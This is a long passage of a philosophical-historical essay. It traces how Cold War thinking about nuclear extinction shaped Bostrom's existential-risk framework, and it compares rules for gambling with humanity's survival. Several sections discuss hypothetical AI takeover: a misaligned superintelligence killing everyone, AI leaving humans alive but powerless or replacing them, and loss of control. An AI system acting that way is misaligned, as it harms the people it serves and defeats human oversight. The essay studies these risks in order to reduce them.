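The influence is plain in how Bostrom ranked the dangers. He listed the sudden ways humanity could end roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. For more on superintelligence, he referred readers to a long technical document that Yudkowsky had put online in 2001.

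Bostrom's acknowledged source on AI was a contemporary, but Good's ideas still reached these writers. Bostrom cites an essay on the "technological singularity" by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, which quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins by crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good is the one clear case of a thinker who worried about both the bomb and intelligent machines and whom AI risk writers credit by name for a central argument. They adopted his argument about machines improving machines, but not his hope that those machines would settle the Cold War.

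People working on AI risk later began to look for precursors to their ideas. Muehlhauser (2012), then head of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. It includes Good's 1959 remark about Utopia or extermination, and D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), listed under the idea that a military arms race could hasten a takeover by machines. The timeline is good evidence of what people in the field knew by 2012, but poor evidence of what had shaped their thinking ten years earlier, because a search for precursors can turn up works that none of them had read at the time.

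Some Cold War language appears in writing on AI risk without a source. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky calls smarter-than-human intelligence "the way to close the window of vulnerability". Around 1980, American hawks had used "window of vulnerability" for a period in which, they feared, Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Yudkowsky may not have had this earlier use in mind.

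Transhumanism also shaped what Bostrom counted as a disaster. One of his four categories, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life continues but people never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. Under this definition, a peaceful and prosperous world that stayed human for ever would be an existential catastrophe. The signatories of the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto, who asked their readers to remember their humanity, would probably have disagreed.

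### How historians tell the story

Beard and Bronson tell a continuous story, starting in 1945, of curious and brave people, many of them scientists, working to keep humanity alive through one danger after another. Both belong to the institutions they describe. Bronson ran the *Bulletin*, Beard works at the Cambridge centre, and Rees co-edited the book in which their chapter appears. Their account of the organisations is reliable, but they say less about whether the arguments were passed down too, and the reference lists suggest that many were not.

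Beard and Torres date the field's emergence to the early 2000s and treat everything earlier as prehistory. They divide the field into three waves: a transhumanist one, then one tied to longtermism and the effective altruism movement after 2009, and most recently one that draws on disaster studies and environmental science. SJ Beard co-wrote both this account and the previous one, so they are presumably meant to be compatible. They are, if the previous one is a history of people's concern about extinction and this one is a history of a research field with its own name and definitions. Beard and Torres also mention the International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which John Somerville founded in 1983 and which one might have expected to connect the earlier concern to the later field. Neither Somerville nor his organisation appears in Bostrom's references or acknowledgements.

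In *X-Risk* (2020), the intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan traces the discovery of human extinction much further back, to the Enlightenment. Thinkers then stopped assuming that nature or God would always keep the universe supplied with rational beings, and so could see the end of humanity as a permanent loss. His claim is about when people could first conceive of extinction, and the bomb could still have changed what they did with the idea. Beard and Torres point out that until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists had not agreed on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe.

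Hecker is more critical of the field, and argues that its members wrongly believe they are almost alone in studying these risks. The thesis cites Rees, who wrote in 2017 that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed them, and Bostrom, who in 2009 counted "three serious books and one major paper". Hecker thinks such claims show how little the field knows about itself, because Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Anders had already written about what modern technology does to human agency and human values. Their approach was different, though, as Hecker grants. They wanted to understand the new condition, whereas existential risk researchers want to reduce the danger. Bostrom could therefore reply that he was counting only books that shared his aim. But Hecker's argument is that he and others missed something useful, which requires only that the earlier work resemble theirs,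 not that they borrowed from it.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods report that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means, despite the word's link to existentialism. The shared word is weak evidence of a connection, since in Bostrom's definition it refers simply to humanity's existence and future. Their comparison of how existentialists and Bostrom view mortality is more informative. Existentialists treat it as a condition of human life that people have to interpret and live with, while Bostrom, they argue, treats it as one of the problems that a posthuman future should solve.

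### Why Anders is missing

Language is the obvious explanation for Anders's absence. He wrote his main book, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, in German, and it had no complete English translation until the mid-2020s, so most of the people who built the field could not have read it. Hecker noted in 2018 that several of Anders's works were still untranslated, and had to translate passages into English for the thesis.

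Late translation made Anders harder to find, but it cannot be the main reason Bostrom does not cite him. Anders's essay on the hydrogen bomb had been available in English since 1956, and Bostrom does cite Schopenhauer in a German edition. He also leaves out writers who were easier to find in English. Jaspers's book on the bomb was available in English from 1961 and Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* from 1984, and Schell wrote in English for *The New Yorker*.

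Bostrom's circle probably matters more. The people he thanks include the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas and several English-speaking philosophers trained in logic and probability. They had little reason to recommend Anders or Jaspers. Schuster and Woods say that the old rift between this kind of philosophy and the European kind does not explain away the omission, particularly in a field whose members are proud of crossing disciplines. Their criticism is reasonable, but the rift may still have caused the omission.

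The recent revival of interest in Anders came too late to affect how nuclear-age ideas reached writers on AI risk. The scholars behind it, including Van Munster, Sylvest, Hecker, Schwarz and Bousquet, all study politics or international relations. The first of their work on Anders appeared in 2014, twelve years after Bostrom defined existential risk.

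## Why would extinction be worse than the deaths it involves?

A catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would cause about eight billion deaths. Several writers of the nuclear age thought humanity would lose something beyond those lives, and most writers on existential risk agree. They disagree about what this further loss is and who suffers it. The answer determines how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that a few people survive.

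### Deaths that nobody remembers

Morgenthau thought the additional harm fell on the dead themselves. In his 1961 essay, as Bousquet summarises it, he described three ways people have come to terms with dying. The oldest is to believe in a life after death, which he thought modern secular societies could no longer do. The second is to gain some control over death by choosing it, as people do when they give their lives for a cause. The third is to leave something behind. Famous people hope that posterity will remember them, while others rely on their families or on having added a little to a civilisation that continues.

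He argued that nuclear war would take away the last two. A sacrifice has meaning only if an identifiable person chose death over life. His examples, in the passages that Arms Control Wonk reprints, include Leonidas at Thermopylae and Socrates drinking the hemlock. Someone who dies along with tens of millions of others has not made that choice. Nobody would be left to remember the dead either, which he illustrated with the example of Hector dying at the same moment as everybody who could mourn him.

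This explains why a person might reasonably dread dying in a universal catastrophe more than dying alone. But the argument does not apply only to extinction, because destroying one society and all its records would do much the same to its members, even if people on other continents survived. It also proves too much, because humanity will end one day whatever anyone does. No memory could last for ever, so Morgenthau would need to explain how long is long enough. Finally, future people matter in his argument only as an audience, so non-human readers of our records would do just as well.

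### The people who would never be born

Schell (1982) argued that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves because it also prevents births. He accepted that a death means less when no world survives it, but he refused to value future generations only as people who will remember us. He compared valuing them that way to a philanthropist using the needy to display his own virtue.

"Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth", he wrote, and he imagined two catastrophes to separate the two losses. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and may one day repopulate it. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the world slowly empties without anyone's life being shortened.

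He also raised the most serious difficulty with his own argument. The living would not suffer from the loss of future generations, because they would be dead, and the unborn cannot regret anything. He asked who would miss human life if it ended, and said the only honest answer was "Nobody". He admitted that in this sense extinction is no loss, because a loss requires someone to suffer it. He did not think judging humanity's worth from outside would solve the problem. Usefulness, justice and beauty all presuppose people, and anyone who pictures a god or an alien regretting our absence has "covertly manufactured a survivor".

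The first of Schell's two answers was that the threat of extinction harms people who are already alive, because they marry, make art and pass laws on the assumption that others will come after them. He thought the threat was already corrupting these activities, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. The symptoms he described, from pornography to Action painting, all have more likely causes.

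His second answer was to ask about survival instead of extinction. He argued that although people who are never born cannot complain, those who are born can be glad of it, so the living should want future people to be born "for their own sakes". This answer is better than his first, but it assumes that a benefit is worth giving even when nobody would be worse off without it.

He did not promise that future people would be happy. By bringing them into existence, the living would give them every kind of suffering along with everything else in life, and only then could try to reduce it. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had taken a more extreme position. He observed that earlier moral thinkers took humanity's presence for granted and asked only how people should behave. Modern technology had turned that presence into "an object of obligation", and he proposed a new rule that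 people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

Jonas modelled the wording on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But he pointed out that Kant's test cannot protect the future, because a person can want the present generation to enjoy itself at the cost of all later ones without contradicting himself. The duty to continue humanity's existence must therefore have another basis, and Jonas insisted that it would hold even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness, or immorality outweighed morality. It protects the existence of beings who can have duties. His rule against gambling with humanity's existence rests on the same idea.

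Jonas could not prove this. He wrote that the ultimate grounds for the duty "can only be metaphysical", and near the end of the essay he admitted he was stuck, because modern science had eroded the foundations from which people once derived norms. His 1979 book tried to supply the missing grounds by arguing that beings capable of responsibility are responsible, first of all, for keeping that capacity in the world. This step is doubtful, because a duty to keep one's promises does not imply that there must always be people making promises.

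Still, showing that the future will be small or unhappy would not refute Jonas, because the duty he describes does not depend on either. But that duty might therefore require humanity to continue in great misery, unless such a life would no longer count as "genuine".

Jaspers rejected the idea that humanity's survival comes before everything else. He held that all life, not only an individual's, "can be staked and sacrificed" for a life worth living (quoted in Bousquet). Schell replied that humanity, unlike a person, has no others to die for. In practice, he wrote, one or two countries would be sacrificing everyone else and all their descendants. Schell's argument is stronger, because people who have not agreed to die are not making a sacrifice.

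### Five hundred trillion people

Unlike these writers, Sagan (1983) tried to count the unborn, in a *Foreign Affairs* article on the climate after a nuclear war. Some people had argued that a war killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one killing several hundred million. Sagan replied that if he had to put a number on extinction, he would include the people who would never be born.

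His calculation has three assumptions. The population stays the same size, which his total implies is about five billion. People live for about 100 years on average. And humanity lasts for ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years, so the number of people still to come is

5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion.

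That is a million times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million people.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact assumptions. If people live for 70 years, the total rises to about 700 trillion. If humanity lasts one million years, a common estimate of how long a mammal species survives, the total falls to 50 trillion, which is still 100,000 times the toll of the smaller war. A more serious problem is that most of these people would be born only if humanity avoided a nuclear war and then survived every other threat for millions of years. The figure therefore measures how many future lives a war could prevent, and the likely number may be far smaller.

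Sagan also counted possible losses that the number did not capture, including human culture, scientific knowledge, the planet's evolutionary past, and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, since they had helped to build their descendants' future. The last is close to Morgenthau's concern, though Sagan applied it to people who were already dead.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Later writers on existential risk quote this comparison more than any other. Parfit thought the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He expected most people to think the opposite, because the 99 per cent war already involves nearly all the deaths. He argued that civilisation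 is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so if 1 per cent of people survive, most of human history may still lie ahead.

Sagan's figures show how large the difference could be. With five billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them causes 4.95 billion deaths. Killing everyone would add only 50 million deaths, but it would also prevent up to 500 trillion births, about 100,000 times the number of people killed in the 99 per cent war.

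Parfit relied on more than a sum of this kind. He thought that people who want as much happiness as possible would agree with him, and so would people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future. This makes his argument harder to dismiss than Sagan's, but the argument leaves out what Morgenthau and Schell had said about the lives people are leading now. Parfit compares whole histories from outside, which Schell had called an evasion.

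His comparison also depends on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 1 per cent never rebuilt a civilisation, the loss would be nearly as great as extinction for those who care about science and art. Bostrom included this possibility in his definition of existential risk.

### From extinction to lost potential

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A genocide that destroys a people is local and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom divided such risks into four kinds.

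| Kind | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bang | A fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value, or keeps hardly any of them |

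Of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, only a "bang" has to kill everyone. Schell worried about the people who would never exist, whereas Bostrom's categories also cover people who do exist but live much worse or more limited lives than they might have.

Bostrom's definition of a bang also refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to human beings, so he might not have to call it a disaster if machines replaced people and flourished. Jonas clearly would, because he wanted human life to continue.

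Bostrom and Jonas also differ over whether unhappiness could weaken the case against extinction. Bostrom states that his definition assumes it is not worse to be alive than not to exist. He grants that extinction should not count as a disaster if Arthur Schopenhauer was right that nonexistence is better, whereas Jonas's duty makes no exception for that possibility.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people the future could contain if humanity left the Earth. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. About that many lives would be lived each century, which is 200 million times Sagan's total for ten million years.

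His higher estimate counts simulated minds running on enormous computers instead of biological people. He assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

Sagan's estimate needed only the existing population and a guess, based on the lifespans of other species, at how long humanity would last. Bostrom's lower estimate assumes that people will settle other galaxies, and his higher estimate of 10³⁸ lives also assumes that simulated minds have experiences and count as people.

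Sagan's future people would exist as long as nobody wiped out their ancestors, but the larger number Bostrom envisaged would exist only if humanity developed extremely powerful technology, probably including some of the kinds he feared. The unborn therefore became a reason to build such technology eventually, as well as to avoid extinction. Bostrom thought safety should come first, because galaxies last so long that a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of their potential. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

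### Can anyone lose by never being born?

In 1973, before Sagan and Bostrom made these estimates, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality asks us to make people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they might have had, because no such child exists. If he is right, the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion people or Bostrom's 10³⁸ does not make extinction worse, and Parfit's greater difference is only the deaths of the last 1 per cent.

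Parfit had a reply, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts a policy that uses up a country's resources and also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are hard but still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Yet most people think the government did something wrong, so morality must be about more than harm to particular people.

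This is a good reply to the claim that only such harm matters, but it does not show that adding happy people makes the world better. Narveson's defenders can say that whoever comes to exist should live well, and still not mind how many people there are.

Another reply begins with a judgment most people share, that it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in constant agony. If a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, a good life should presumably be a reason to do so. Narveson's side answers that the suffering child would exist and could complain, while a happy child who was never born could not. Schell had noticed the same difference, but he took it as a reason to let people be born.

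If every possible happy life counts, and enough of them always make up for lower quality, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and by 1984 he had found no satisfactory theory that avoided it. Anyone who measures the stakes by Bostrom's totals has to accept this conclusion or explain why, at some point, more lives stop making up for lower quality. Jonas, and readers of Parfit who care most about science, art and justice, do not have to add up lives.

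In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be terrible if it involved violence, fear and early death, but people disagree about whether the absence of human beings afterwards makes extinction any worse. On what Torres calls an "equivalence" view, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On a "further-loss" view, such as Parfit's, the absence is also bad.

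Schell's sterilising substance is an imperfect test of these views. Schell thought the last people would live through "barren, bitter decades" watching the end approach, so one could object to the sterilisation entirely on their behalf. A better test is to imagine that everyone freely decides not to have children, and that the last generation lives comfortably and dies content. Anyone who still finds this a great loss holds a further-loss view, while someone who finds it merely sad, or not even sad, probably does not.

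Schell would have condemned even a unanimous decision by everyone to die, because it would also cancel future generations who had not been consulted. His objection applies equally to extinction through childlessness. But nobody can consult people who will never exist, and since Schell had admitted that extinction has no loser, it is hard to say whom the decision would wrong. Bostrom mentions a real group, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which hopes that people will stop reproducing, though he thought it very unlikely that they would.

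Nuclear war and an AI takeover would be involuntary, so people on both sides have strong reasons to prevent them. An equivalence view rules out only the claim that the empty world afterwards is an extra harm, which could make extinction thousands of times worse than a catastrophe with a few survivors.

### Would a contented humanity be a disaster?

Bostrom's estimates make it harder to accept that a peaceful world which stays human forever would be a crunch, and so an existential catastrophe. Ten million peaceful years on Earth would contain Sagan's 500 trillion lives, but a settled supercluster would contain 200 million times as many in its first full century. If the number of lives is what matters, those ten million years are much closer to extinction today than to the settlement of the supercluster. Parfit's readers were presumably thinking of a long human history on Earth when they agreed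 that losing it would be a tragedy, yet that history seems negligible compared with a settled supercluster.

One reply is that a humanity that stopped developing could not protect itself and would eventually die out in some natural disaster. That is a reason to learn to deflect asteroids, and perhaps to settle other planets, but neither requires anyone to become posthuman.

Bostrom also gives a milder standard, which conflicts with his account of a crunch. He describes a terminal risk as one that destroys its victims or radically reduces their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". People who aspire to remain as they are would lose nothing by that standard, yet they would still be living through a crunch.

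Ord's definition of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, suggests a better reply. People keep their potential as long as they could still change course, even if they choose not to. They would destroy it only if they, or someone else, permanently removed that choice. This makes the charge much less damaging, but it also implies that the loss of 10³⁸ future lives cannot be what makes a catastrophe so bad, because a humanity that kept its options open and never left the Earth would forgo those lives without suffering a catastrophe.

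### What the argument about AI needs

The basic argument about AI risk does not depend on the value of future generations. If a misaligned system killed everyone, eight billion people would die, and Narveson would have as much reason to prevent that as Parfit. Even a 1 per cent chance of this means 80 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people), about as many as the Second World War caused.

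Counting future people matters when comparing AI with other dangers. Someone who ranks AI above nuclear war or pandemics because those would probably leave survivors is relying on Parfit's view that killing everyone would be much worse than killing nearly everyone. Future people also matter when judging very small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which is serious but comparable to many ordinary dangers. Sagan's estimate of future lives adds an expected 500 million people who would never be born.

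Future people matter even more to the question of whether to delay. If a pause in AI development reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million lives, counting only people alive today. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a pause of more than about 16 months would lose more lives than it saved. That is a very generous assumption about AI, and a larger reduction in risk would justify a longer pause, up to about 13 years for ten percentage points. But the delay of ten million years that Bostrom considered is justified only if people not yet born also count. He accepted in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have reason to want speed as well as safety.

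An AI takeover might also leave everyone alive and comfortable but with no say over the future. People could object to that on their own behalf, since most want some control over their lives and their countries. But they would need something like Bostrom's idea of lost potential to call it as bad as extinction. If AI systems replaced humanity but led good lives, someone who judges outcomes by adding up lives might even prefer the replacement. Anyone who still considers the replacement a catastrophe, apart from the deaths, needs a reason to care about human beings in particular. Jonas tried to give such a reason, but Bostrom's definition leaves it out.

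## May anyone gamble with the survival of humanity?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were probably the first people to ask whether a planned experiment could kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the reaction had spread around the Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they worried that German scientists were working on a bomb for Hitler, so they decided to continue and work out the size of the risk as they went.

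### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

A patch of very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if the patch gains energy faster than it loses it.

Three of the project's physicists, including Teller, wrote up the calculation in 1946, the year after the first test, as Los Alamos report LA-602. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the worst. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided and that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

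The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The three physicists still mentioned a remote chance of the air burning in some more complicated way. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

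Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had fewer doubts. In an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he recalled being completely certain before the test that the air would not catch fire, and worrying only that a part he had helped design might fail. He had been more guarded in public after the war, when *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

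### Compton's three in a million

Compton told a more alarming story. In an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, he said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He also said he had set a limit. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Compton would have stopped the test if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and it was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

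Kent, a physicist, finds it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 supports this doubt, because it compares energy gained with energy lost and does not yield a probability. But Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, and infers that he probably gave the figure. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because the only evidence is one magazine article published 14 years after the test, and Compton died three years later, in 1962. Even if Buck quoted him correctly, Compton may have been putting a number on what had only been a feeling at the time.

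If the limit was real, it is unclear whether it was strict or reckless. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War killed on an average day. But if Sagan's 500 trillion future people also count, the expected loss rises to 1.5 billion lives. Compton's comparison with Nazi slavery had lost its force by the test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May.

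Any limit this low faces a further problem. As Bostrom (2013) explains in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the chance that a calculation contains a serious mistake may be much greater than the calculated risk. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is badly wrong, and in those cases the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

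### Jonas's ban on gambling

Jonas would have rejected the search for an acceptable number. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he ruled out staking humanity's existence or nature on an attempt to improve life, whatever the odds. He thought that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so he allowed that a statesman might take a very great risk to save his country from a terrible evil. That exception doesn't cover most large technological projects, which are meant to improve conditions that people can already bear.

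This ban develops the imperative from Jonas's essay of the early 1970s, that people should protect the permanence of genuine human life. He also worded it as a duty not to compromise the conditions humanity needs to continue indefinitely on Earth. His broadest version was a duty to include "the future wholeness of Man" among one's aims.

Jonas addressed this to governments more than to individuals. Kant's test concerns an imagined world in which everyone acts alike, but Jonas pointed out that the effects of modern technology are real. They add up, and later generations have to act in circumstances that past experience doesn't prepare them for. People can therefore do more than they can foresee the results of, and he thought a responsible policy had to begin by admitting this ignorance.

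The heuristics of fear is Jonas's method for making decisions despite it. A heuristic is a way of finding something out. In passages quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), Jonas argues that people know what they do not want much sooner than what they want, so imagining a loss shows them what they value. He calls this "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, but not the last.

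Jonas also gave the bad forecast priority over the good one, a separate step that needs its own defence. Fear may show that people value freedom or the survival of their grandchildren, but it does not show how likely they are to lose either. STIAS's *What is a Rational Response to Catastrophic Risk?* (2025), the summary of a research project at a South African institute, defends Jonas by arguing that ordinary people's rules of thumb can be better guides to catastrophic risks than expert cost-benefit analysis. This is plausible where the experts had to invent their probabilities, but it does not help someone choosing between two frightening courses of action.

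Jonas thought people could lose humanity's nature without anybody dying. His examples included giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn, calming aggressive people with electrodes in the brain, and redesigning future generations through genetics. He asked who the "image-makers" would be, and what standards and knowledge they would use. Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view, that never becoming posthuman would be an existential catastrophe. He had read Jonas by 2005, and Franzini Tibaldeo notes that he criticised Jonas that year as a conservative thinker.

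Jonas did not want to stop all technology. He wrote that only the "headlong race" of progress was over, not "guarded progress". In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. The principle, now found in many environmental laws and treaties, is roughly that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it.

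### Is survival worth any price?

Compton told Buck that he preferred slavery to the risk of extinction. Jaspers had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Bousquet explains that Jaspers thought people are most fully human when they are prepared to sacrifice their lives for something beyond life. In his view, life without freedom was only biological persistence, so the world must not get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life". He therefore treated totalitarian rule and nuclear war as equal dangers.

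Totalitarian rule and extinction are equally bad only if totalitarian rule lasts. The Nazis held power for 12 years, and the Soviet Union collapsed 33 years after Jaspers published his book. Many people who had lived under these governments, or their children, later became free, which could not have happened if everyone had died. Jaspers could not have known how long Soviet rule would last, but he had already seen one totalitarian state destroyed.

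Jaspers's comparison of a repressive regime with extinction would be much more plausible if the regime could never fall. In 2002, Bostrom described how this might happen when he included a repressive world government among existential risks. He imagined a regime that used advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself safe from rebellion. He also suggested that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals and so rule the world according to the group's values.

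The two men would still object to the regime for different reasons. Jaspers cared about freedom, whereas Bostrom worried that the regime would achieve only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. Bostrom would also count a government that permanently stopped technological progress as an existential catastrophe, even if its citizens were otherwise free. Jaspers would have had no reason to think such a government as bad as the bomb.

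Jonas's position is harder to establish. He wrote that "the existence of mankind comes first", and he discussed whether a well-meaning tyranny, or even a deliberate public deception, might be needed to prevent ecological disaster. Some critics therefore call him an authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these remarks as warnings, to persuade people to change willingly before they were forced to. He may well have, but his principles seem to allow a temporary tyranny if nothing else could save humanity. They would not allow a permanent one that took away people's capacity for responsibility, which he most wanted to preserve.

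### Choosing between two disasters

Cold War governments could not avoid all risk. The United States risked nuclear war if it kept its nuclear weapons and Soviet domination if it gave them up. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for such choices in a 1980 article, "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice".

Kavka's disaster avoidance principle applies when people cannot put reliable numbers on either of two possible disasters but can judge which would be worse and which is more likely. He argued that it is rational in such cases to choose the option with the lower chance of disaster. He thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so under his principle it was rational to keep the weapons, even though a war would be worse. Considering only the worst possible outcome would have led to the opposite choice, disarmament.

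The principle makes sense only if the two disasters are comparably bad, as Kavka recognised. Suppose domination is ten times as likely as a war that kills everyone, but extinction is a thousand times as bad. Risking the war because it is less likely would then be a serious mistake. Jaspers, who thought the two dangers equally grave, could have accepted Kavka's principle. Schell could not, because he thought extinction was worse than any disaster that leaves people alive.

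### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a different rule, maxipok, under which people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Like Kavka's principle, maxipok compares probabilities of disaster, but it counts only existential catastrophes.

Bostrom justifies this by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. In the 2013 paper he assumes that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each lives for about a century, that makes

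1 billion × (1 billion ÷ 100) = 10¹⁶ lives.

Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. Nobody could measure so small a change in risk. With Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, almost any other good deed looks trivial compared with a tiny reduction in existential risk.

This is a weakness as well as a strength, because when the stakes are so large, the recommendation depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and a small error in one of them can reverse it. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

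Maxipok is also less cautious than it sounds. Bostrom contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Every action carries some risk of extinction, so the worst result is always that everybody dies. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is best if they are doomed, and Bostrom jokes that they should all start partying. Under maxipok, they should choose the action that makes survival most likely, so they may take a dangerous action if the alternatives are more dangerous.

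### Where the rules disagree

Suppose a company could build a superintelligence today with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the company succeeds, the machine will prevent all further deaths, which is again a very generous assumption. If the company waits ten years, it can build the same machine with no risk.

Building now would cause an expected 80 million deaths among the eight billion people alive. Waiting would allow about 600 million deaths, at 60 million a year. Someone who counts only living people and wants the fewest expected deaths should therefore build now. Jonas would forbid building, because the company would be staking humanity's existence on an improvement. Maxipok also implies waiting, and so does expected value if Sagan's future people count. A 1 per cent chance of losing 500 trillion lives is an expected loss of five trillion.

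Now suppose that during the ten years of waiting there is a 2 per cent chance that an engineered disease will kill everyone, and that the machine would have prevented it.

| Rule | Waiting is safe | Waiting carries a 2% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas's ban on gambling | Wait | Unclear |
| Expected value, living people only | Build now | Build now |
| Expected value, including future people | Wait | Build now |
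| Maxipok | Wait | Build now |

Jonas and Bostrom agree about the first case, although they would give different reasons. In the second case, a 1 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable under maxipok because it avoids a 2 per cent one. It is unclear how Jonas's ban applies, because humanity's existence is at stake whatever the company does.

### Compton's number and the case for a halt

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, called on developers to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He estimated it at about 90 per cent.

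Publishing a figure would at least force a company to reveal how large a gamble it was prepared to take on everyone else's behalf. But comparing that figure to Compton's makes it seem more reliable than it would be. The physicists could calculate how fast hot air would gain and lose energy, whereas nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligence would behave. The physicists' report is a better model than Compton's number, because they made the most dangerous assumptions they could and checked whether the air would still fail to burn. An AI developer would likewise need to show that people would keep control even if the system were as capable and as badly misaligned as it could plausibly be.

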